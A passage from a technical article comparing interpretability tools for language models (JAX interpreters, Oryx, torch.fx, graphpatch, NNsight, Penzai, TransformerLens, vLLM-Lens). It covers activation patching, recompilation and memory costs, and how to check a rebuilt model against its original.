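    jaxpr, env = closed.jaxpr, {}                # env: variable -> value

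    def read(v):
        return v.val if isinstance(v, core.Literal) else env[v]

    env.update(zip(jaxpr.invars, args))
    env.update(zip(jaxpr.constvars, closed.literals))
    for i, eqn in enumerate(jaxpr.eqns):
        inputs = [read(v) for v in eqn.invars]
        out = eqn.primitive.bind(*inputs, **eqn.params)
        outs = out if eqn.primitive.multiple_results else [out]
        if i == site:                            # added
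            outs = [patch(outs[0])]              # added
        env.update(zip(eqn.outvars, outs))
    return [read(v) for v in jaxpr.outvars]

run_with_patch(closed, (q, k, v), 6, jnp.zeros_like)     # all zeros
```

Equation 6 (counting from zero) computes `j`. The experimenter can patch in the pattern from another input by passing a function that returns the saved array.

JAX can trace the interpreter itself, so `jit`, `vmap` and `grad` work on it. That makes attribution patching possible without touching `attend`:

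```python
def metric(delta):
    out, = run_with_patch(closed, (q, k, v), 6, lambda p: p + delta)
    return out[-1, 0] - out[-1, 1]

slope = jax.grad(metric)(jnp.zeros((5, 5)))
```

Flax's `perturb` adds zeros in the same way, but only where the model's author has called it.

A real model needs a longer interpreter. According to JAX's guide, its example interpreter relies on internal functions that may break at any time, and it does not handle operations that contain their own jaxpr, such as a call to a compiled function. `attend` therefore writes out the softmax step by step, because `jax.nn.softmax` has a custom derivative rule and JAX records it as a single equation with a smaller jaxpr inside. JAX also records a `jax.lax.scan` loop over blocks as one equation, whose inner jaxpr describes a single block. Editing that inner jaxpr changes every block, as it did with interceptors in Flax.

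A prompt of six tokens also needs a new jaxpr. If the Python code has an `if` that tests an array's shape, the jaxpr contains only the branch taken during tracing.

### Oryx's harvest

Oryx, a probabilistic programming library built on JAX, includes a transformation called `harvest` for reading and replacing values. Its vocabulary comes from Mathematica. The model's author marks a value with `sow`, giving it a name and a tag. `reap` then turns the model function into one that returns the marked values (TensorFlow, *oryx.core.reap*), while `plant` turns it into one that uses other values in their place (TensorFlow, *oryx.core.plant*).

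```python
from oryx.core import sow, reap, plant

def attend(q, k, v):
    weights = jnp.exp(q @ k.T / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5)
    pattern = weights / weights.sum(axis=-1, keepdims=True)
    pattern = sow(pattern, tag="activation", name="pattern")
    return pattern @ v

saved = reap(attend, tag="activation")(q2, k2, v2)       # {"pattern": ...}
output = plant(attend, tag="activation")(saved, q, k, v)
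```

The last two lines are a complete activation patching experiment, and both calls return pure functions that JAX can compile. By default, marking two values with the same name and tag in the same context raises an error, so a 28-block transformer needs 28 names. The append mode collects repeated values in a list instead, and the clobber mode keeps only the last one.

`harvest` works on traced code, but it reaches only the values that someone has marked. This is also the main limitation of hook points, but `harvest` has the advantage that an experimenter can add a mark to any JAX function without adopting a neural-network library.

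Oryx may no longer be under active development. TensorFlow's API page for Oryx's interpreters was last updated in May 2024, though the code may have changed since. Because `harvest` depends on JAX's tracing machinery, anyone starting a project with it should first run the example above on their version of JAX.

### Graphs in PyTorch

PyTorch normally executes operations one at a time and keeps no editable list of them. Reed, DeVito and colleagues (2021), in *torch.fx*, introduced a library that makes one. They wanted to help programmers with changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, but the graph suits interventions as well. `symbolic_trace` runs the model on a stand-in object that records what the code does to it. Here it traces the PyTorch `Head` from the first section:

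```python
from torch.fx import symbolic_trace

traced = symbolic_trace(head)
print(traced.code)
```

Apart from statements that free memory, the result is:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    w_q = self.W_Q(x)
    w_k = self.W_K(x)
    w_v = self.W_V(x)
    getattr_1 = w_k.T
    matmul = w_q @ getattr_1
    getattr_2 = w_k.shape
    getitem = getattr_2[-1]
    pow_1 = getitem ** 0.5
    truediv = matmul / pow_1
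    softmax = torch.softmax(truediv, dim = -1)
    matmul_1 = softmax @ w_v
    w_o = self.W_O(matmul_1)
    return w_o
```

torch.fx generates this Python code from the graph, in which each line is a node. The names come from the operations, so the attention pattern is now called `softmax`. The linear layers remain calls to modules because torch.fx does not look inside PyTorch's built-in layers unless the user tells it to. It also leaves shapes open. The scale is still a calculation here, while the jaxpr contained the number 2.0, so this graph works for prompts of any length.

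To redirect the head to the first token, as the Gemma 7B experiment did, the researcher adds a node after the softmax:

```python
def to_first(pattern):
    first = torch.zeros_like(pattern)
    first[..., 0] = 1
    return first

graph = traced.graph
for node in list(graph.nodes):
    if node.target == torch.softmax:
        with graph.inserting_after(node):
            edit = graph.call_function(to_first, (node,))
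        node.replace_all_uses_with(edit)
        edit.args = (node,)                      # edit itself still reads node
traced.recompile()
```

`traced` is an ordinary PyTorch module that shares its weights with `head`, and `head` keeps its original steps. This makes `traced` much like an edited copy in Penzai.

### Patching by node name with graphpatch

graphpatch builds an interface for activation patching on such graphs. It extracts them with `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, and gives every intermediate tensor an address. The library's own example zeroes the node `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th block. Patches last until the end of a `with` block, and PyTorch can take gradients through them.

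The first part of that address comes from the model's modules and is easy to read, but the last part only identifies one of several multiplications. graphpatch's *Working with graphpatch* says such names are not always intuitive and suggests checking each node's `_code` attribute, which gives the line of the original model code behind it. graphpatch raises an error at once if an address doesn't exist, whereas Penzai and TransformerLens by default accept a search that finds nothing.

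`torch.compile` supports only part of Python. When it reaches code it cannot trace, it normally splits the graph, runs that code as usual and starts a new graph afterwards. When graphpatch cannot compile a module, it wraps the module whole, so users can patch only its inputs, outputs, parameters and buffers. According to graphpatch's *Notes on compilation*, this happens silently unless the user sets `error_on_compilation_failure`. The user can also write the graph for such a module by hand and give its nodes meaningful names, which is somewhat like rebuilding a layer for Penzai.

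The developers tested graphpatch 0.2.3 with version 4.45.2 of Hugging Face's transformers library. That transformers version predates the change to Qwen and Llama layers in 4.54, so users of recent models should check that their nodes still exist.

### NNsight and the forward pass as source code

In NNsight, the user writes an intervention as ordinary Python inside a tracing context:

```python
import nnsight

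gpt2 = nnsight.TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
blocks = gpt2.transformer.h

with gpt2.trace("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex"):
    blocks[0].output[:] = 0                      # overwrite
    resid = blocks[6].output.save()              # read
```

According to the nnsight package page for version 0.8.4, the code block runs interleaved with the real forward pass. Its first line waits until the model has computed block 0, receives the actual tensor and changes it, and the model then continues with the changed tensor. Older descriptions can mislead because they describe deferred execution. For example, in the description by NDIF, the project that runs NNsight experiments on remote machines, the code block builds an "intervention graph" that NNsight runs later.

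Since the values are real, the user can print them or test them with an `if`, but interventions must follow the order of the model's computation, so the edit to block 0 has to come before the read from block 6.

`.output` belongs to a module, which leaves the attention pattern out of reach. NNsight's `source` feature rewrites the code of a module's `forward` method so that the user can also read and change the results of individual function calls inside it. nnterp uses this feature for attention patterns:

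```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

gpt2 = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)

with gpt2.trace("Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex"):
    pattern = gpt2.attention_probabilities[5]    # [prompt, head, query, key]
    pattern[:, :, 1:, 0] = 0                     # no attention to token 0
    pattern /= pattern.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    logits = gpt2.logits.save()
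```

The `1:` skips the first token's row. The corresponding example in nnterp's documentation removes attention to the first token from every row. In GPT-2 the first token can attend only to itself, so this would leave its row all zeros, and dividing the row by its sum would give NaN ("not a number"). Attention in the next block would then spread the NaN to every other token.

nnterp hides the work of finding the right call. To support a new architecture, according to Dumas, someone has to explore the forward pass, find where the code computes the pattern (usually the last step is dropout), write a function that points there and test it. He calls the feature "very implementation sensitive", since a new Hugging Face release can break it by renaming a variable. `print_source()` shows where in the code the current hook sits.

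### One edit in a tree, a graph and source code

All of these tools can change the attention pattern after the softmax, but they differ in what the researcher has to know and in what can go wrong:

| | Penzai's tree | Traced graph | Rewritten source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find the place | search for `Softmax` inside `Attention` | find the operation that computes the pattern | read `forward` and find the call |
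| Name | the layer's type | a letter in a jaxpr, or an operation such as `softmax` in PyTorch | the function that the code calls |
| After a change to the original model code | unaffected, because Penzai has its own copy | numbers and names can shift | the call can move or disappear |
| When a branch depends on the data | both options must be part of the model | depends on the tracer | the branch runs as ordinary Python |

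A small change to the source code can make a graph edit target the wrong value. Programmers usually subtract the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, to avoid overflow. This doesn't change the attention pattern, but in `attend` it adds three equations before `exp`, so equation 6 now computes the exponentials instead of the pattern. An experiment that halves the result of equation 6 still runs without an error, because the shapes match. The next steps then divide each row by its sum, which cancels the change, so halving the attention pattern appears to have no effect.

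Searching by operation is safer than counting. In PyTorch, a search for `torch.softmax` would still work after this change, but it would miss the same calculation under another name, such as `torch.nn.functional.softmax`. NNsight users face the same problem when a call's name changes, though a missing name is easier to notice than a number that leads to the wrong value. The Penzai query keeps working, but Penzai's copy of the model doesn't receive any later fixes or changes to the original.

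The tracers handle data-dependent control flow differently. If a model's code contains `if scores.max() > 10:`, JAX cannot trace it, because the placeholder has no value to compare. The programmer has to use `jax.lax.cond`, which records both branches inside one equation. torch.fx also stops with an error. Reed and colleagues count this as an advantage over PyTorch's older `jit.trace`, which runs the model on an example and records only the branch that the example took. With `torch.compile`, a data-dependent `if` breaks the graph, and in graphpatch the module may then become opaque. NNsight is affected least because the model actually runs, but an edit to a call in one branch has no effect on a prompt that takes the other.

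None of the capture methods can capture a value that the code never produces. Many models use fused attention routines such as Flash Attention, which calculate the output without storing the full attention pattern. Attention then appears as a single operation in the graph and a single call in the source. To expose the pattern, nnterp has to switch the model to the slower "eager" implementation. In Penzai's `Attention` layer, the pattern always exists as a separate array.

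### How much of Penzai's advantage comes from JAX

Treating a model as data does not require JAX. Researchers can print, search and edit a torch.fx graph, then run the result in PyTorch. The PyTorch forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, by NNsight's developers, asks whether PyTorch needs "something like penzai or nnsight", which suggests that either would fill the same gap.

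JAX does make a traced program easier to edit correctly. Each variable in a jaxpr receives its value once, so replacing it changes every later use and nothing else. PyTorch lets code overwrite part of a tensor, and two tensors can share memory. As Reed and colleagues point out, a tool that changes such a program must make sure the change is safe. JAX also requires functions to be pure, which is why `grad` and `vmap` work on an edited model without special support.

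A researcher can search a Penzai model for a softmax because Johnson made softmax a named layer and each architecture was rebuilt from such layers. Functional purity does not supply these names. If a researcher ran `make_jaxpr` on Penzai's version of Gemma 7B, `Softmax`, `ApplyRoPE` and `ConstantRescale` would become equations with lettered variables, like those of any other JAX model. A PyTorch developer could also write a small named module for each step, and TransformerLens goes part of the way with its hook points, but these modules would not be immutable like Penzai's layers.

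## Costs in compilation, memory and model coverage

Training code compiles one step and then repeats it for days or weeks. Levanter puts the forward pass, loss, gradients and weight update into a single function under `jit` so that the XLA compiler can optimize them together (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*). Interpretability experiments keep changing the model, and some changes make JAX recompile the whole function.

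### What makes `jit` compile again

JAX reuses a compiled program as long as the structure, shapes and types of the arguments stay the same:

| Change between two runs | New compilation? |
|---|---|
| changing the numbers in a weight matrix or mask | no |
| inserting, removing or moving a layer | yes |
| changing the value of a static field | yes |
| using a longer prompt or a larger batch | yes |
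| switching from 32-bit to 16-bit weights | yes |
| dividing the same arrays among devices differently | yes |

Some causes of recompilation are easy to overlook. An experiment that passes `0` and then `0.5` as a scaling factor compiles twice, because the first is an integer and the second is a float. JAX treats a function in a static field as unchanged only if it is the same object, so storing a new `lambda` there on each pass through a loop causes a new compilation each time. JAX logs the reason for each new compilation when the `jax_explain_cache_misses` option is enabled.

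Prompts of many different lengths are a common cause of recompilation. A researcher can pad them on the right to a few standard lengths. In a model with a causal mask, the padding cannot affect earlier tokens, so the logits at the last real token stay correct.

Text generation has the same problem, because each new token makes the text longer. Without a key-value cache, generating 100 tokens could require 100 compilations. With a cache of fixed size, JAX needs one program for the prompt and another for adding a single token.

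Skipping `jit` may be quicker for an edit that will run only once. JAX then executes the operations one by one, as PyTorch normally does, which makes the run slower but avoids the long compilation.

### Ablating 448 heads one at a time

Suppose that Gemma 7B takes 60 seconds to compile and half a second to run. These times are only illustrative. Ablating each of its 448 heads in turn takes

$$T = 60\,c + 0.5 \times 448 \ \text{seconds},$$

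where $c$ is the number of compilations. The runs themselves take less than four minutes, so $c$ decides whether the experiment fits into a coffee break:

| How the researcher makes the edit | $c$ | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| insert a layer in one block, with the head's number in a static field | 448 | about 7.5 hours |
| insert a layer in one block, with an array that selects the head | 28 | about 32 minutes |
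| insert a mask in every block and change its numbers | 1 | under 5 minutes |

The layer from the induction-head experiment allows the fastest version, because the mask is an array. Here `score` is the function from that experiment, which ablates the heads and measures how well the model predicts the digits:

```python
frozen = pz.freeze_params(model)

@jax.jit
def effect(mask, model):                         # mask: [28, 16]
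    named = pz.nx.wrap(mask).tag("blocks", "heads")
    return score(named, model, token_seq, late)

masks = (1 - jnp.eye(448)).reshape(448, 28, 16)  # each ablates one head
scores = [effect(mask, frozen) for mask in masks]
```

`effect` takes the model as an argument because reading `frozen` from the surrounding code would make JAX treat billions of weights as constants of the program. That can slow compilation badly and use extra memory.

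`vmap` can run several masks at once:

```python
grouped = jax.jit(jax.vmap(effect, in_axes=(0, None)))
scores = [grouped(g, frozen) for g in masks.reshape(56, 8, 28, 16)]
```

On a short prompt, an accelerator spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. When it runs eight masks as a group, it can use each weight eight times per fetch, so the group should take much less than eight times as long as one mask.

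All eight masks share one set of weights, but each needs its own activations. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the logits for the 41-token prompt take 42 MB per mask in 32-bit precision. That comes to about 0.3 GB for a group of eight and 19 GB for all 448 masks. On a 1,000-token prompt, the logits for eight masks take 8 GB. The researcher therefore has to choose a group size that fits in memory. `jax.lax.map` with its `batch_size` option does the same grouping inside one compiled program.

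### Stacked layers and `scan`

Much training code stacks the weights of identical blocks to shorten compilation. Instead of 28 matrices of size $m \times n$, it stores one array of size $28 \times m \times n$, and `jax.lax.scan` applies the same block to each slice:

```python
def forward(stacked, x):
    def step(x, p):                              # p: one block's weights
        return block(p, x), None
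    x, _ = jax.lax.scan(step, x, stacked)
    return x
```

The model no longer contains a separate object for the sixth block. A researcher can still change that block's weights, for example with `stacked["out"].at[5].set(0)`, but cannot replace its MLP layer with a linear approximation, because the loop runs the same code for every block.

If the intervention has the same form in every block, the researcher can give the loop one extra number per block:

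```python
def run(stacked, keep, x):                       # keep: 28 numbers
    def step(x, inputs):
        p, k = inputs
        return x + k * (block(p, x) - x), x
    return jax.lax.scan(step, x, (stacked, keep))
```

Setting `keep[5]` to zero skips the sixth block, and moving the zero to another position does not cause recompilation. As its second value, `step` returns the residual stream before the block. `scan` collects these values into one array, so this version also returns the activations.

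To replace a block with something different, the researcher can split the loop:

```python
def part(a, b):
    return jax.tree.map(lambda w: w[a:b], stacked)

x = forward(part(0, 5), x)
x = new_block(x)                                 # replaces the sixth block
x = forward(part(6, 28), x)
```

This keeps most of the saving in compilation time, but targeting another block changes the lengths of the two loops, so JAX compiles again.

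The most flexible option is to unstack the weights into 28 separate blocks and use an ordinary Python loop, but this takes longer to compile. The Penzai model in the induction-head experiment has this form, so a selector can find each block's softmax. Slicing copies arrays in JAX, so the weights may take up twice their usual memory during the conversion.

### Memory for copies and activations

Edited copies share their unchanged arrays with the original, so ten variants with different inserted layers take up hardly more memory than one.

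Editing the weights takes more memory because JAX arrays are immutable, so changing part of an array outside a compiled function creates a whole new one. Gemma 7B's embedding matrix has about 256,000 rows of 3,072 numbers. Zeroing one row creates another matrix of about 1.6 GB, and keeping twenty such variants takes over 30 GB.

Saved activations take more memory as the text gets longer. In Gemma 7B, saving the residual stream after each of the 28 blocks takes a total of 172 KB per token in 16-bit precision, or 172 MB for 1,000 tokens. Attention patterns grow with the square of the length. Saving them for all 448 heads in 32-bit precision takes 1.8 GB for 1,000 tokens and 115 GB for 8,000.

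The best remedy is to reduce the activations to the required results inside the compiled function. The induction-head search needs one score per head, so the function can return 448 numbers and let the compiler discard the attention patterns. TransformerLens users can limit the cache with `names_filter` or move it to the computer's main memory with `device`.

Some studies need the activations themselves, for instance to train another network on them. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, considers collecting activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about a year of GPU time, so Goodfire aims for tens of thousands of tokens per second. Saving one layer's residual stream from Gemma 7B for all 3 billion tokens would also take up 18 TB of storage.

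With sharding, the user specifies how JAX should divide arrays among devices, and the compiler adds the communication between devices. Kilaru and Hall explain that Levanter users can change the division in a configuration file without touching the model code. Johnson's Penzai also includes sharding utilities.

Sharding reduces some kinds of memory use more than others. If Gemma's attention heads are split across four devices, each device holds a quarter of the attention patterns. But the residual stream sums contributions from all heads, so each device usually holds a full copy. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for reading and changing activations in the vLLM inference server, therefore records the residual stream on only one of the devices that hold identical copies. It then losslessly compresses the activations and moves them to main memory.

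### How fast PyTorch tools are now

Johnson's 2024 remark about sampling and multi-device computation in TransformerLens is out of date. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists options for splitting a model across GPUs and limiting memory use on each, and its `generate` method uses a key-value cache by default.

Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* in April that the new `TransformerBridge` class did not yet support the old multi-GPU setting, `n_devices`. The current class does, although the TransformerLens migration guide still describes the setting as removed.

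NNsight can run on the user's own machine or on NDIF's servers, according to the nnsight package page, and it also has a version that runs on vLLM. Inference servers like vLLM are fast partly because they combine tokens from many requests in a single forward pass. An intervention for one request must then change only that request's tokens, so vLLM-Lens looks up where each request begins and ends before applying a change.

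The developers of *vLLM-Lens* compared several tools on one GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token:

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face transformers | 8.1 times as long |
| NNsight on vLLM, version 0.6.3 | 10.6 times as long |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as long |

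The developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimized their plugin for, and they do not state the version of TransformerLens. The NNsight figure may be out of date. In a provisional test, a development version of NNsight took as long as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times as long on four.

In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine, which is broader than vLLM-Lens. It offers 34 hook points with the same names across architectures, while vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In an actual analysis of that model, the Jacobian Lens, interp-engine was about 7 times faster and gave the same outputs. The announcement doesn't give the hardware or batch size, and the detailed results are in a separate file.

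None of these figures includes Penzai, so they do not show how it would compare. They also provide little evidence about the ablation of 448 heads, which needs no text generation. An inference server has a strong case for work that generates a lot of text or uses models with hundreds of billions of parameters. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100 GPUs each.

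### Rebuilding each architecture

Before anyone can edit a model in Penzai, someone has to write its forward pass as a tree of Penzai layers and convert the original weights. The weights may need to be rearranged as well as renamed, because codebases can differ in the order of dimensions and in whether they store the query, key and value weights in a single matrix.

Johnson lists Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B and the Pythia models as supported by Penzai. A May 2025 copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the same families and describes version 0.2. At that time, the latest change to the repository was from 26 April 2025. The index counted 75 commits by six people, and its measure of how evenly they shared the work implies that one person made 67 of them. The README also says that Penzai is not an officially supported Google product.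 Anyone planning a long project therefore has reason to check the repository's recent activity and be prepared to maintain a copy.

TransformerLens gave up reimplementation because adding new models was, according to Larson, the biggest difficulty of its first two versions. `TransformerBridge` instead wraps the Hugging Face model, and needs only an adapter that maps the model's parts to standard names:

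| Tool | Model code | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Penzai | rebuilt from Penzai layers | Gemma, Llama, Mistral, GPT-NeoX/Pythia |
| TransformerLens 2.0 | rebuilt in one common class | about two dozen model families |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | wraps Hugging Face | 48 architectures, 9,000 models |
| nnterp | wraps Hugging Face through NNsight | over 50 model variants |
| interp-engine | runs on vLLM by default | over 50 validated models |

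The numbers are counts of different things, but the gap is large. Researchers can load Qwen and DeepSeek models in TransformerLens, whereas Penzai's list includes neither family.

Wrapping a Hugging Face model gives the user less control over the forward pass. The old `HookedTransformer` could start a run at a chosen layer. According to TransformerLens, its bridge cannot, because Hugging Face's code runs the loop over the layers. An experiment that repeatedly changes block 20 on the same prompt therefore has to recompute the first 20 blocks every time. A Penzai user can avoid this by building a `Sequential` from the later blocks and starting from a saved residual stream.

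AI models may reduce the work that both approaches require. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to write the first draft of an adapter. A similar tool could draft a Penzai version of a model, but the researcher would still have to check whether the draft computes the same thing as the original.

### Checking a rebuilt model against the original

The basic test is to run both versions on the same tokens and compare their outputs. Differences in settings can make a correct model look wrong, so the researcher has to match these first:

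- **Tokens:** Pass token IDs instead of text, since one library may add a token at the start and the other may not.
- **Precision:** Use 32-bit weights in both versions. JAX may also use less precise matrix multiplication on accelerators unless told otherwise.
- **Attention code:** Fused and ordinary attention round differently. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* switches the Hugging Face model to "eager" attention for its component tests.
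- **Weight processing:** `HookedTransformer` changes the weights on loading, in ways that preserve the predictions but alter some activations and logits.

One of these changes, folding, moves the learned scale $g$ and bias $b$ of a normalization layer into the linear layer that follows it. With $\hat{x}$ as the normalized input and $W$ as the linear layer's weights,

$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat{x} + Wb.$$

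The linear layer's output stays the same, but its input changes from $g \odot \hat{x} + b$ to $\hat{x}$. Another change, centring the unembedding, subtracts the same number from every logit at a position. The softmax cancels this, so the probabilities match even though the logits do not. `TransformerBridge` keeps the raw weights by default, and its logits and activations match Hugging Face's rather than those of the older class, according to TransformerLens.

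This test compares log-probabilities, so a constant shift in the logits does not matter. `name` is the model's Hugging Face name, `ids` a list of token IDs, and `rebuilt` the Penzai version with 32-bit weights:

```python
import numpy as np
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.float32, attn_implementation="eager")
with torch.no_grad():
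    logits = original(torch.tensor([ids])).logits[0]
    expected = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=-1).numpy()

with jax.default_matmul_precision("float32"):
    tokens = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.array(ids)).tag("seq")
    logits = rebuilt(tokens).unwrap("seq", "vocabulary")
    actual = np.asarray(jax.nn.log_softmax(logits, axis=-1))

error = np.abs(actual - expected).max(axis=-1)   # one number per token
```

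The two versions will not agree exactly because they add numbers in different orders. Running the original on two kinds of hardware shows how much difference rounding alone can make. Checking only the most likely next token is too weak a test, since a model with a faulty layer will often still predict the same token.

The pattern of errors can help locate a mistake. If the error grows with the token's position, the position encoding is a likely cause. If all positions are wrong, the researcher can compare the residual stream after each block and look for the first large jump. The test should include prompts as long as those in the planned experiments. For example, the first version of Mistral 7B limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, so a rebuilt model without the window would pass every test on shorter prompts.

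Intermediate values can differ even when outputs match, as with Penzai's rescaled queries. A researcher who plans to ablate heads should therefore also ablate the same head in both versions and compare how the outputs change. Lin reports that, while validating interp-engine, Neuronpedia found several incorrect outputs in other tools through such comparisons and helped to fix them.
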